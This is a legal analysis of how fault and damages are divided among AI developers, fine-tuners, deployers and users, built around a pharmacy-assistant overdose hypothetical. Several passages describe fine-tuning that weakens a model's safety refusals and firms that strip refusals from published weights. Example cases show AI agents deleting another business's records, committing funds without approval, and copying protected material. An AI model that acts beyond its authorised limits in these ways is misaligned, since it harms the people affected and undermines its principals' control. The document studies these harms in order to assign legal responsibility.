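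The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states, would make it much harder for developers to pass on responsibility. To do so, a developer would have to prove that someone else had changed the model's capabilities, behavior or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change was the proximate cause of the harm. A change would not count if it were routine fine-tuning or prompt engineering, or if the developer knew or should have known that releasing the model would enable it.

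Under that last exclusion, the developer would remain the manufacturer of the uncensored assistant, because developers know that people strip the refusals from published models. Few changes would qualify for the exception. One might be a customer using a previously unknown trick to get harmful training data past a developer's screening. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, including by fine-tuning it, the bill would treat each of them as a manufacturer.

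Foresight matters under both the model bill and the EU's rules, but they create different incentives. The EU tests depend on what the developer actually foresaw in its original assessment. A developer might benefit from writing a thin assessment, because more of its customers' changes would count as unforeseen and could make the customers responsible. Under the model bill, a developer would gain nothing by leaving an obvious danger out of its paperwork.

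### Custody of structure and behavior

French law divides responsibility another way, by custody. Under Article 1242 of the Civil Code, people are liable for harm caused by things in their custody, even if they were not at fault. Since a 1941 case about a stolen car, custody has meant the power to use, direct and control the thing, and normally only one person has it at a time.

In a 1956 case about an oxygen cylinder that exploded during delivery, the Cour de cassation held that the lower court should have asked whether the person holding the cylinder could control all of its elements. The case led French courts to divide custody of such objects. Whoever handles the object has custody of its behavior, but the manufacturer may keep custody of its structure if nobody else can check the inside. The courts later applied this distinction to exploding drink bottles, but in 2003 they refused to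 apply it to cigarettes.

In a model, the structure would be the weights, and the behavior, in the French sense, would cover the system prompt, the connected records and the arrangements for checking answers. This division works well for the narrowing prompt. The pharmacy chain directs how the model is used, but the toxic dose comes from weights the chain cannot inspect, so the developer would be liable. A firm that retrains downloaded weights takes custody of the structure. For the hosted pharmacy copy, custody of the structure is hard to assign, because the fine-tuner chose the training data while the developer ran the training and still holds the weights.

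An exploding cylinder usually has either an internal flaw or a history of rough handling, but every answer from a model depends on both its weights and its instructions. It is also unsettled whether anyone can have custody of something intangible under Article 1242. EU product liability rules now govern most claims against manufacturers over unsafe products, so French courts have little room to hold a developer liable through custody of structure.

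### Testing the original model

Hacker and Holweg think that a compute threshold is useful but not enough, because a small amount of training can have large effects. They would add "consequence scanning", a structured review of whom a change could harm and how. Anyone who modified a model would become its provider if the change passed the threshold or the review revealed major risks. Letting a model look up documents in an ordinary company archive would rarely make someone a provider, but giving it a nuclear regulator's files might. A system prompt would count only if it added a serious danger, for example by telling the model to produce hate speech. Anyone who became a new provider under the AI Act would also be a new manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, so businesses would face one test instead of two.

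To decide who caused the harm, Hacker and Holweg would run the same tests on the original model and the modified one. If the original didn't produce the harmful output, only the modifier would be liable. If it did in a statistically significant number of cases, the developer would be liable, and both may be liable if both contributed. They also propose a voluntary repository of original models. If a developer had not deposited its model there, new legislation could presume that the original was at fault unless the developer proved otherwise.

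Suppose testers ask a model and its fine-tuned copy 10,000 questions each about doses, and the original approves 4 toxic doses while the copy approves 200. Most of the danger clearly came from the fine-tuning. But almost any model will fail a few times if testers ask enough questions, so a court would still have to decide how many failures are too many.

The comparison can also miss a flaw in the original model. A model may refuse every dangerous request in testing, yet almost any further training may weaken its refusals. Such a model would pass, and the fine-tuner would bear all the liability for a weakness the developer could have reduced. A fairer test would also train the original and rival models on a few harmless datasets and compare how much their refusals weaken.

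Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that existing rules wrongly treat fine-tuning as ordinary use. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" because it changes what a model will do, how risky it is and where it can safely be used. Zhang would base liability on the ability to control those changes. Fine-tuners would owe a duty of care throughout the fine-tuning process and would be separately liable for their data. They would also have to disclose risks and keep records, and an objective standard would determine which new capabilities they should have foreseen.

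Zhang's theory fits a fine-tuner who works alone on downloaded weights better than one who uses a developer's service, where the two companies share control. But the duty to keep records would help in either case, because comparing two versions of a model requires having both.

The table shows whom each rule would probably treat as the maker or hold responsible for the harm.

| Rule | Harmless data weakens a hosted copy's refusals | A firm strips refusals from published weights | A prompt only narrows the task |
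|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Developer, plus the fine-tuner if it sells the copy as its own | The firm, and perhaps the developer if its license counts as consent | Developer, plus the pharmacy chain for its own app |
| AI Act guideline for models | Developer | Developer, unless the Commission looks beyond the threshold | Developer |
| AI LEAD Act | Depends on the definition of substantial modification | The firm, plus the developer if it contributed | Developer |
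| Model bill | Developer, perhaps with the fine-tuner | Developer, perhaps with the firm | Developer |
| French custody | Unclear | The firm | Developer |
| Hacker and Holweg | Fine-tuner, if the original refuses | The firm | Developer, if the original makes the same mistake |

### What a developer can foresee

Research on fine-tuning makes it hard for a developer to call weakened refusals a surprise. Harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards, a finding that *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) traces back to 2023. The paper adds that the choice of harmless examples makes a difference. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that training on data with no harmful content and no examples of refusals disrupts the mechanism that produces refusals. A set of pharmacy conversations could easily fit that description.

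The subject of fine-tuning data is a poor guide to its risk. In the *RefusalGuard* experiments, fine-tuning on grade-school math problems substantially weakened two models' safeguards, though less than harmful data did. A consequence scan would probably miss this effect if it relied on Hacker and Holweg's suggestion that well-curated industrial data generally raises no major concerns.

Both the developer and a commercial fine-tuner should therefore know about the general danger. They can't reliably predict how a particular dataset will affect the model, as Nakao and Takemoto's mixed results for medical models suggest, so the obvious precaution is to test the fine-tuned copy. Some training methods protect refusals better but can make a model worse at its task. In one test, a small Qwen model solved 63.5% of the math problems after training with RefusalGuard's method, compared with 72.5% after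 ordinary fine-tuning. Courts would count that drop in accuracy as part of the burden in Hand's formula.

Deliberate removal of safeguards is even easier to foresee. Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it should assume that someone will remove the refusals, and consider what the model could do without them. If the model's answers would add little to an internet search, publishing may be reasonable. If the model could help an untrained person make a chemical weapon, refusals are not an adequate precaution, and the developer would need to remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private. The model bill would have courts consider whether the developer had tested how easily fine-tuning could remove the safeguards.

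The developer could still win on causation. If the poisoner could have got the same help from a dozen other uncensored models, the victim would probably have been poisoned anyway. This argument weakens the further the developer's model was ahead of anything else available to download.

### All to the modifier, or a share for both

The argument for moving all responsibility to whoever modifies a model is that the fine-tuner chose the data and knows what the copy is for, while the developer of a downloadable model may not know that the copy exists. If developers had to pay for harm caused by every altered version, some would stop publishing weights or offering fine-tuning. Under a clear rule, fine-tuners would also know that nobody else will test their copies for them.

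But an all-or-nothing rule gives the developer little reason to make its refusals durable, even where it could do so more cheaply than its customers. If a thousand fine-tuners each spend $5,000 to build a test of refusals, the total is $5 million. A developer that hosts their copies might build one test for $200,000 and run it on all of them for $100 per copy, a total of $300,000.

Such a rule also works badly when there is no single change to blame. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to set its alarms after surgery. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarms may become less reliable because they were designed around the old scores. Each system may look acceptable when tested alone. Small updates can also add up to a large change, and Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically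 review them together.

Sharing responsibility is therefore the better rule for hosted fine-tuning, where either company could have tested the fine-tuned copy. For the uncensored assistant, the firm that removed the refusals should bear nearly all the responsibility, unless the developer published a model that was clearly too dangerous to release without them. A prompt that only narrows the task is no reason to excuse the developer.

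The two sides are closer in practice than they seem. Hacker and Holweg would hold both companies liable when both contributed, and the AI LEAD Act would allow the same. The larger difference is over who must prove where the flaw came from. The model bill puts that burden on the developer, whereas Hacker and Holweg would do so only if the developer had not deposited its original model. In an ordinary negligence case the burden falls on the claimant, and a customer with liver damage is unlikely to have access to either version of the model.

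## How courts and juries turn fault into percentages

When a developer and a fine-tuner share responsibility for an injury in the United States, a jury usually decides how large each share is, writing a percentage beside each name on a verdict form so that the total comes to 100%. In England and continental Europe, judges choose the figures and give reasons. Most of these courts weigh how blameworthy each party's conduct was and how much it contributed to the harm.

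The more blameworthy party can be the one that contributed less to the harm, as with the developer's skipped test and the pharmacy employee's forgotten dose limit. If the injury would not have happened without each party's carelessness, no party's carelessness was more necessary than another's. Courts therefore judge causal contribution more loosely, by how directly the conduct led to the harm, how late it came, and how much it raised the danger. Suppose the skipped test would have led to a fix that removed half of a model's toxic answers, while the dose limit would have blocked 99% of them. Both omissions may have been necessary for a particular overdose, but leaving out the dose limit exposed customers to about twice as much avoidable risk.

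### What the law tells them to weigh

Section 8 of the American Law Institute's restatement on apportionment (2000) lists two factors for jurors to consider when assigning percentages. The first is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether the person knew of the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. The Institute's commentary adds that a person's abilities count. A frontier developer with a large safety team therefore has less excuse than a five-person fine-tuner, even though the same standard of care applies to both. The causal connection is weaker if the conduct was remote from the injury, or if it was dangerous mainly because of a different risk. For example, a developer that was careless about cyberattacks but only slightly careless about medicine should bear little of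 the loss from an overdose.

The leading British case is *Jackson v Murray*, a Scottish appeal that the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015 under the same 1945 Act that applies in England. A 13-year-old girl got off a school minibus and stepped into the path of a car whose driver had not slowed down for the bus. Lord Reed compared how blameworthy each of them was and how much each one's actions contributed to the accident. He admitted that nobody can measure either factor, and that the two kinds of blame are "incommensurable" because the driver endangered someone else whereas the girl neglected her own safety. British judges tend to give drivers a larger share because a car can do much more damage than a pedestrian. A claimant could make the same argument about a developer whose single mistake reaches millions of users.

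English judges set the claimant's share of the fault first, by comparing the claimant with all the defendants together. In a case that reached the House of Lords in 1988, two careless drivers hit a pedestrian who had crossed against the lights. The trial judge thought all three equally to blame and awarded the pedestrian two thirds of the loss. The Law Lords held that he should have compared the pedestrian with both drivers combined, and upheld an award of half. So a customer's share of the fault shouldn't shrink merely because the model passed through three companies instead of one. An American jury that fills in every party's percentage on the verdict form at once may find this harder to avoid.

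Article 2055 of the Italian Civil Code divides a loss among wrongdoers by the seriousness of each one's fault and the extent of its consequences. When in doubt, Italian courts presume that all were equally at fault. That presumption could decide many AI cases, because it is often impossible to reconstruct what each company's training did to a model. It would also favor a careless firm whose missing records created the doubt.

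Article 1478 of Quebec's Civil Code mentions only the seriousness of each person's fault as a basis for dividing liability, and a victim who was partly to blame also bears a share. A fault counts only if it helped cause the injury. German judges, by contrast, give most weight to causal contribution.

### Dividing the customer's $1,000,000

Suppose the evidence in the pharmacy case shows four lapses. Because the launch was two days away, the developer skipped a dosing test that its competitors all run, so nobody discovered that its model could overlook the single-dose limit. The fine-tuner checked that its copy answered questions well but not that it still refused dangerous ones. The pharmacy chain never connected the assistant to the dose limits already in its prescription software. The customer ignored a general warning under every answer.

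The developer looks the most blameworthy. It knew that models make dosing errors, and it skipped a $20,000 test to save two days. But two other companies had a later chance to catch the mistake. The chain's lapse was the last before the injury, and its dose limits would have stopped almost any overdose, whatever was wrong with the model. The fine-tuner unknowingly removed the refusals that would have sent the customer to a pharmacist. The customer's lapse was the mildest, since they ignored a routine warning in a pharmacy's own app.

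| | Blameworthiness alone | Causal contribution alone | Equal weight to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Fine-tuner | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Pharmacy chain | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Customer | 10% | 10% | 10% |

No court averages scores like this, but the table shows the disagreement. If both considerations get equal weight, the developer is responsible for $300,000 of the loss, the fine-tuner for $200,000, the chain for $400,000 and the customer for the remaining $100,000. A Quebec judge might start nearer the first column of figures and a German judge nearer the second. On the same facts, that choice would move $200,000 between the developer and the chain.

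Different facts would change the shares further. If the developer had hidden a failed test from the chain, its share could rise above 50% and the chain's would fall. If the developer had warned every business customer in writing that the model needed a dose filter, a 10% share for the developer would be more realistic. The developer would bear no fault if it had met the standard of care.

The fine-tuner's share depends mostly on what it could have known. A court would raise that share if the developer's documentation had advised customers to retest refusals after training, and lower it if the developer had assured them that its safeguards would survive training. The chain's share depends most on complaints. If three customers had reported wrong doses and the chain had left the assistant running, the chain might bear 60% or more of the fault. If the fine-tuner had told the chain that the assistant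 already had a dose limit, the chain would have been much less careless and the fine-tuner more careless.

The customer might bear 30% of the fault for ignoring a specific warning next to the dose, but none if the assistant had said that a pharmacist approved the answer.

### A carmaker and a careless driver

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury divided responsibility between the maker of an automated system and a careless user. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

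In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Reuters (2025) reported that compensatory damages came to $129 million, of which Tesla owes about $42.6 million. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may not work with juries.

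The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Florida allows these only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so the jurors evidently thought Tesla was at least grossly negligent. Yet they gave it half the share of fault they gave the driver, McGee, who was looking for his phone. These findings are consistent if the jurors thought McGee's inattention was the more direct cause of the crash. A developer might therefore receive a modest percentage of fault and still owe large punitive damages.

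The judgment is not final. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and several of its supporters, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), filed briefs on July 9. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counts only the compensatory damages Tesla owes for its 33% share of fault, that limit would be about $128 million, so the fault percentage would also affect the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026) page listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling appears to have followed.

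The case is only a rough guide to how juries will treat developers. Tesla made both the car and its software, so the jurors had no chain of companies to compare. McGee injured bystanders, whereas the pharmacy customer was careless only about their own safety, and courts tend to judge that kind of carelessness more leniently.

### Mock jurors and the AI's share of the blame

An American verdict form has no line for software, because only people and organizations can legally be at fault. Jurors who blame the software anyway may have to assign its share of the fault to one of the parties on the form. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested which party receives that share. The study recruited 199 American adults online and gave each two of four invented cases, each with a loss of $100,000.

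In one case, a fan makes fake recordings of an influencer crying for help, and a scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped. In another, a man gives a friend an AI's diet plan and adds his own advice to fast, which damages the friend's already diseased kidneys. In the third, an editor uploads an unpublished novel to an AI system that later reproduces long passages for strangers. In the last, an AI agent trying to fix a restaurant's slow website deletes another business's records from a shared server.

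The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI system. They then learned that the AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault once more, while an on-screen calculator showed how much each party would pay.

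Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. Participants blamed the AI far more often in the novel and server cases, where it had plainly helped cause the loss. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they use every day were barely more likely to blame the AI. Some participants judged the AI as they would an employee. One gave the agent 65% of the fault for deleting business data "without checking with anyone first" and gave none to the company that made the agent.

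In the first phase, three participants divided the fault for the leaked novel identically, assigning 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, one participant moved the AI's 15% to the company. Another raised the remaining shares in proportion, to 12% for the author, 47% for the company and 41% for the editor. The third assigned 25% to the author, 30% to the company and 45% to the editor. If the law reduced the award by the author's share, the third participant's change from 10% to 25% would cost the author $15,000.

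Nguyen and colleagues use "leakage" to mean that some of the AI's share of the blame ends up with the victim or the user instead of the company. Leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), measured against a baseline in which the company absorbs all of the AI's share. The blame leaked to the user alone in 31 of those answers, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. Measured against proportional scaling, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

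The lower figure is better evidence of a real shift. The 73% figure depends on the assumption that the company should answer for everything the AI does, as an employer answers for its employees, and people reasonably disagree about that policy. We would expect someone whose opinions hadn't changed to scale up the shares in proportion. But more than a quarter of the answers increased a victim's or user's share by more than that, simply because the AI was unavailable to blame. A lawyer for the injured customer would do well to tell the jury early that a company is behind every choice the assistant "made".

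The last phase tested whether jurors adjust their findings to reach a result they like. Some participants learned of a rule with a threshold, such as a bar on any award to a victim who was at least 50% at fault. Others learned only of rules without one. After participants learned of a threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group without thresholds. None of the four rules tested had a clear effect by itself. Together they raised the proportion of answers on the side of the threshold that favored the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 7.6 points.

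Participants who moved a share across a legal threshold rarely admitted why. One raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, the level at which it could owe the whole award, and justified this by assuming that the company had promised to keep the data safe, though the case description contained no such promise. Another cut a victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons they had given for 50%.

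The experiment's most important limit for developers is that a single company had both built and deployed the AI in every case, so jurors never had to divide fault among several companies. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a developer and a deployer can divide the risk by contract, but an injured customer may still need a jury to divide fault among a developer, a fine-tuner and a pharmacy chain.

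The participants also differed from a real jury. All had university degrees, they read a paragraph instead of hearing witnesses, and they never discussed a case with one another. For some of the thresholds, few participants started close enough to be tempted to change their answers. In the test of contributory negligence, fewer than a quarter of the answers initially put the victim's fault between 1% and 20%, where a sympathetic juror might round down to zero.

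Real verdicts suggest that juries bend their percentages more. In *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (2012), Eli Best and John Donohue compared verdicts across American states and found that juries were less likely to put a victim above 50% at fault in states where doing so bars the victim from recovering damages. Jurors who have watched an injured person testify for a week may well care more about the outcome than someone reading a paragraph online. But the comparison is observational, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, and the cases may differ between states. A lawyer who is paid only if the client wins has little reason to go to trial in a state with a bar when the client looks 60% at fault. If such cases were missing from those states' verdicts, the same pattern would appear even if every jury were honest.

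### Two methods for courts

Several scholars want to give courts more structure before a judge or jury assigns percentages of fault. The need is growing because a Colorado law will require fault to be divided between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases from January 2027.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a graph in which each person, company and AI system is a point and arrows show who influenced whom. The court labels each arrow with the kind of influence, such as a design choice or a prompt, and weights it as heavy, moderate or light. An AI system can't be liable, so the court uses evidence of how it worked to judge the people and companies behind it. An arrow gets more weight if someone gave the system a dangerous goal, could have foreseen the harm, or left out a feasible safeguard.

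Their main example is an AI agent that, when asked for a market report, sends other agents to copy protected material. The user's arrow is light if the request was innocent, but heavy if the user told the agent to get around a competitor's access restrictions. The developer's arrow is heavy in both cases because the developer gave the agent a weak filter and ignored warnings in its logs.

The graph would help a jury see that the pharmacy case involves separate decisions by three companies. But Mukherjee and Chang offer no rule for converting weights into percentages. If the developer and the chain each had a heavy arrow, the fine-tuner a moderate one and the customer a light one, the result could be 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%, or just as easily 45%, 45%, 8% and 2%. The weights also mix blameworthiness with causal contribution, which hides the conflict between the two that a jury needs to resolve.

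Mukherjee and Chang also don't weigh the human driver's fault in a real accident involving a robotaxi run by the company Cruise. In October 2023, the driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Mukherjee and Chang make a good case that Cruise was at fault, since other companies had designed their vehicles to stop after a crash. But a jury would also have to weigh the driver's fault to set Cruise's percentage.

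Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would have a court use the log of what the user and the AI system did to find the step that caused the harm. The court would then ask whether a person had set the overall goal and whether a chain of logged steps connected that goal to the harmful step. It would also ask whether the system had permission to take that step and whether the step was risky enough that the system should have asked first. The answers show whether the system was a simple tool, was carrying out a person's plan or had drifted from that plan. Yao also covers cases where people follow an AI's advice.

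In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). It was still pursuing his goal, but by a means he had never approved. Yao would look first to the companies that let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation, and would reduce the man's claim if he had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority.

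This method is good at dividing fault between users and suppliers. In the pharmacy case, the court would look at whether the customer saw a confident dose with a vague warning or an answer that disclosed its uncertainty. The method is much weaker at dividing the suppliers' share among them, and Yao often writes "developer or deployer" where a jury would have to choose. A court can't learn from a conversation log that the developer skipped a test six months earlier. When a system has departed entirely from the user's plan, Yao would put the whole loss on the developer, so there would be no percentages to work out.

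Yao acknowledges that the companies most likely to be sued usually control the logs, and would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or incomplete. Nobody has tested the method against actual court decisions. For now, both methods are most useful as checklists. A judge could use Yao's questions to settle the customer's share and the graph to make sure the jury considers each company's decisions, but the jury would still have to choose the numbers.

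### False precision

Critics object that percentages of fault look like measurements when nothing has been measured. *Jackson v Murray* supports this objection. On essentially the same facts, the trial judge put 90% of the responsibility on the injured girl, the Scottish appeal court put 70% on her, and the Supreme Court, by three votes to two, put 50% on her. If her loss had been $1,000,000, she would have received $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 respectively.

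The mock jurors were fairly good at ranking the parties by fault but poor at judging how far apart they were. Nguyen and colleagues had asked them whether each party helped cause the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When a juror's answers made one party look worse than another, the juror gave that party at least as much of the fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. But when a juror's answers about two parties were identical, their shares came within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% at random.

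The pharmacy figures have the same weakness. Ranking the chain above the developer and the customer last is easy to defend, but explaining why the developer should bear 30% rather than 25%, a difference of $50,000, is much harder.

A rough percentage reflects the facts better than the alternatives do. Equal shares would make the customer pay $250,000 for ignoring a line of small print, and putting all the liability on one party would leave two careless companies paying nothing. Lord Reed accepted that different judges could reasonably reach different figures, so British appeal courts change a trial judge's figure only if it falls outside the range of reasonable disagreement.

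Courts can make the figures more consistent by fixing them in advance for common situations. Since 1975, English judges have generally reduced damages for people who weren't wearing a seat belt by 25% if the belt would have prevented their injuries, 15% if it would have made them considerably less severe, and not at all if it would have made no difference. Judges could develop a similar scale for customers who ignore a chatbot's warning, reducing damages more if the warning was specific than if it was general. They would first need to decide enough of these cases to agree on what counts as specific.

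## Who pays when one party cannot

Suppose the jury in the pharmacy case assigns 30% of the fault to the developer, 20% to the fine-tuner, 40% to the pharmacy chain and 10% to the customer. The fine-tuner, a small startup, went bankrupt before the trial with no insurance and nothing left for its creditors. Its share of the customer's $1,000,000 loss is $200,000, which someone else has to bear.

A plaintiff can be unable to collect damages for reasons other than the defendant's bankruptcy. For example, the person who removed the refusals from a published model may be anonymous or live in a country whose courts won't enforce the judgment.

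### Three rules for an unpaid share

Under several liability, each wrongdoer owes only its own share. The developer pays $300,000 and the chain pays $400,000, so the customer recovers $700,000. The jury found the customer 10% at fault, but the customer bears 30% of the loss.

Joint and several liability lets the customer collect the whole award from any one wrongdoer. The award is $900,000, because the customer's own 10% still comes off. The customer could take all of it from the developer, which would then have a claim for contribution against the others. It can't collect from the fine-tuner, so the two solvent firms usually divide the bankrupt firm's share in the ratio of their own shares, 30 to 40:

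developer's final cost = $900,000 × 30 ÷ (30 + 40) ≈ $385,700

chain's final cost = $900,000 × 40 ÷ (30 + 40) ≈ $514,300

Until the chain pays, the developer also carries the risk that the chain will fail too.

Proportional reallocation spreads the unpaid share over everyone who was at fault, including the customer. The court in effect removes the fine-tuner and rescales the remaining 80 points to 100%:

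customer's recovery = $1,000,000 × (30 + 40) ÷ (30 + 40 + 10) = $875,000

The developer pays $375,000, the chain pays $500,000, and the customer absorbs $25,000 of the fine-tuner's share. A customer who was not at fault would absorb none of that share and would recover the full $1,000,000 under either joint liability or reallocation.

### What six sets of rules do with the example

Common-law courts traditionally imposed joint and several liability when several wrongdoers caused a single, indivisible injury. American legislatures began limiting it in the 1980s, when insurance premiums rose sharply and businesses and cities complained of paying for other people's wrongs. State rules differ so much that in 2000 the American Law Institute described five versions without recommending one.

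Under a compromise that California's voters approved in 1986, wrongdoers are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but each owes only its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering. The table therefore assumes that $600,000 of the customer's loss is economic and $400,000 is non-economic.

| Law | Rule | Customer recovers | Who bears the fine-tuner's $200,000 |
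|---|---|---|---|
| California | Joint for economic losses, several for the rest | $820,000 | Developer and chain $120,000, customer $80,000 |
| Colorado | Several | $700,000 | Customer |
| England | Joint and several | $900,000 | Developer and chain |
| Germany | Joint and several, sometimes with a cap for each firm | $900,000 | Developer and chain |
| France | Joint and several | $900,000 | Developer and chain |
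| EU Product Liability Directive, article 12 | Joint and several for firms liable under the Directive | $900,000 | Developer and chain, as national law divides it |

In California, the amount the customer could recover depends on the kind of claim. Courts there hold the companies that made and sold a single defective product jointly liable for all the losses, including pain and suffering. If the courts treated the medicines assistant as a product, the customer could recover $900,000 in California as well.

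In Germany the customer may have to sue both solvent firms to get the full amount. When separate wrongdoers injure someone who was also careless, German courts often compare the victim's fault with each wrongdoer's alone as well as with all of theirs together. Comparing the developer's 30 points with the customer's 10 would limit the developer's payment to $750,000, and the same comparison would limit the chain's to $800,000. The German and French codes both make the solvent debtors cover an insolvent debtor's share. An English judge decides what contribution is just and equitable, and would probably reach the same result.

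The EU Directive applies only if the assistant was defective and each firm counts as a manufacturer or another liable business under its rules. Member states may choose to set up schemes to compensate victims when every liable firm is insolvent.

Colorado's rule can hurt the customer even if no one is bankrupt. A defendant there may ask the jury to assign fault to someone outside the lawsuit. If the chain persuaded the jury to blame an untraceable firm that had altered the model, the customer would lose that firm's share of the damages.

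Other states make joint liability depend on a defendant's share of fault. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole award only if its share exceeds 50%, so the customer would recover $700,000. If the jury had assigned the chain 51% of the fault instead of 40%, the chain would have owed the other firms' shares too.

### The company at 1% fault

Critics of joint liability often cite a 1971 accident at Walt Disney World. A woman was driving on a miniature racing attraction when her fiancé rammed her car from behind. A jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney. In 1987 Florida's Supreme Court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of her $75,000 loss. Florida has since abolished joint liability in most negligence cases.

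A frontier developer could face this problem often, because thousands of businesses build on its model and many of them have little money. Suppose a startup with no assets deploys a medicines assistant that harms a customer, and the jury puts 89% of the fault on the startup, 10% on the customer and 1% on the developer. Under several liability, the developer pays $10,000 of a $1,000,000 loss. Under joint liability, it also covers the startup's share and pays $900,000. Joint liability therefore gives a sympathetic jury a reason to find the developer 1% at fault, and gives the customer's lawyer more leverage in settlement talks.

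The best reply is that a 1% share of the fault compares the developer's fault with that of the other wrongdoers, and doesn't mean the developer caused only 1% of the liver damage. The developer owes nothing unless its own carelessness helped cause the harm, which usually means the customer would not have been hurt without that carelessness. California's Supreme Court reasoned this way in 1978, when it kept joint liability after adopting comparative negligence.

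Several liability also leaves someone paying for a wrong they did not commit. If the customer had been blameless and the startup 99% at fault, the customer would bear $990,000 of the loss and the developer would pay only $10,000. A developer can require its business customers to carry insurance, whereas a pharmacy customer has no way to check a startup's finances. This argument is weaker for a developer that publishes its weights, since it may never learn who is using them.

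These replies work less well when the victim was more careless than the defendant, as in the Disney case. Reallocation handles that situation better. In the startup example, it would split the missing $890,000 between the developer and the customer 1 to 10, and the developer would pay about $90,900 in all. Oregon goes further by protecting any defendant whose share is 25% or less, or no greater than the claimant's. The developer would pay only its $10,000 there.

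Oregon's cutoff would leave even a blameless customer to bear the $990,000 loss. When the victim is not at fault, joint liability is fairer, even if the solvent defendant's share of the fault is small. Jurors can't estimate fault precisely enough for the difference between 25% and 26% to decide who pays.

### Contracts that move the loss downstream

Contracts the companies signed years earlier may change how much each finally pays. A developer can cap what it owes a business customer, often at the fees paid over the previous year. It can also insist on an indemnity clause requiring the customer to cover the developer's liability to other people.

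Suppose the pharmacy chain signed such a clause. The injured customer collects $900,000 from the developer, and the developer bills the chain for all of it. Without the clause, the developer would have borne about $385,700 after contribution. The clause moves that amount to the chain without changing what the customer recovers. But if the chain also went bankrupt, the developer would be left with the loss.

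In its model bill, the Future of Life Institute says frontier developers routinely shift liability this way to firms with limited ability to test the model or make it safer. Developers can reply that the chain chose the setting and its safeguards, and accepted the clause as part of the price. That reply is reasonable for a large chain with its own lawyers, but a small firm that clicks "accept" on standard terms has had no chance to bargain.

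English law has a strict rule on liability for personal injury, but it still lets one business arrange for another to pay. In a 1987 case, the owner of an excavator hired it out with a driver, whose negligence killed a man at a quarry. The man's widow won compensation from the owner. The Court of Appeal let the owner recover that money from the hirer under a clause in the hire contract, because the clause took nothing away from the widow. The statute on contribution also leaves indemnity clauses in force.

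Legislatures can intervene, as most US states have in construction law. They restrict clauses that make a subcontractor pay for the main contractor's own negligence, since the main contractor usually has the stronger bargaining position.

The EU Directive mainly protects the injured person, and no contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to that person. It also lets a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from that company. A small fine-tuner could therefore get such a waiver from the pharmacy chain if the chain counted as the assistant's manufacturer. A frontier developer is too large to qualify and would have to rely on ordinary contract law.

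### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

Colorado has set its own liability rules for one kind of AI harm, unlawful discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which became law on May 14, covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. Its liability rules do not cover a wrong painkiller dose.

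If someone sues over discrimination by such a system, the court must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. Suppose an employer uses a résumé-scoring tool that marks down older applicants, and a rejected applicant proves a $200,000 loss. If the court finds the developer 60% at fault and the employer 40%, their shares would be $120,000 and $80,000.

The act creates no new joint liability but preserves whatever existing law allows, which leaves some doubt about what happens if the employer goes bankrupt. Colorado's general rule of several liability covers deaths and injuries to people or property, and a court would have to decide whether it also applies to a lost job.

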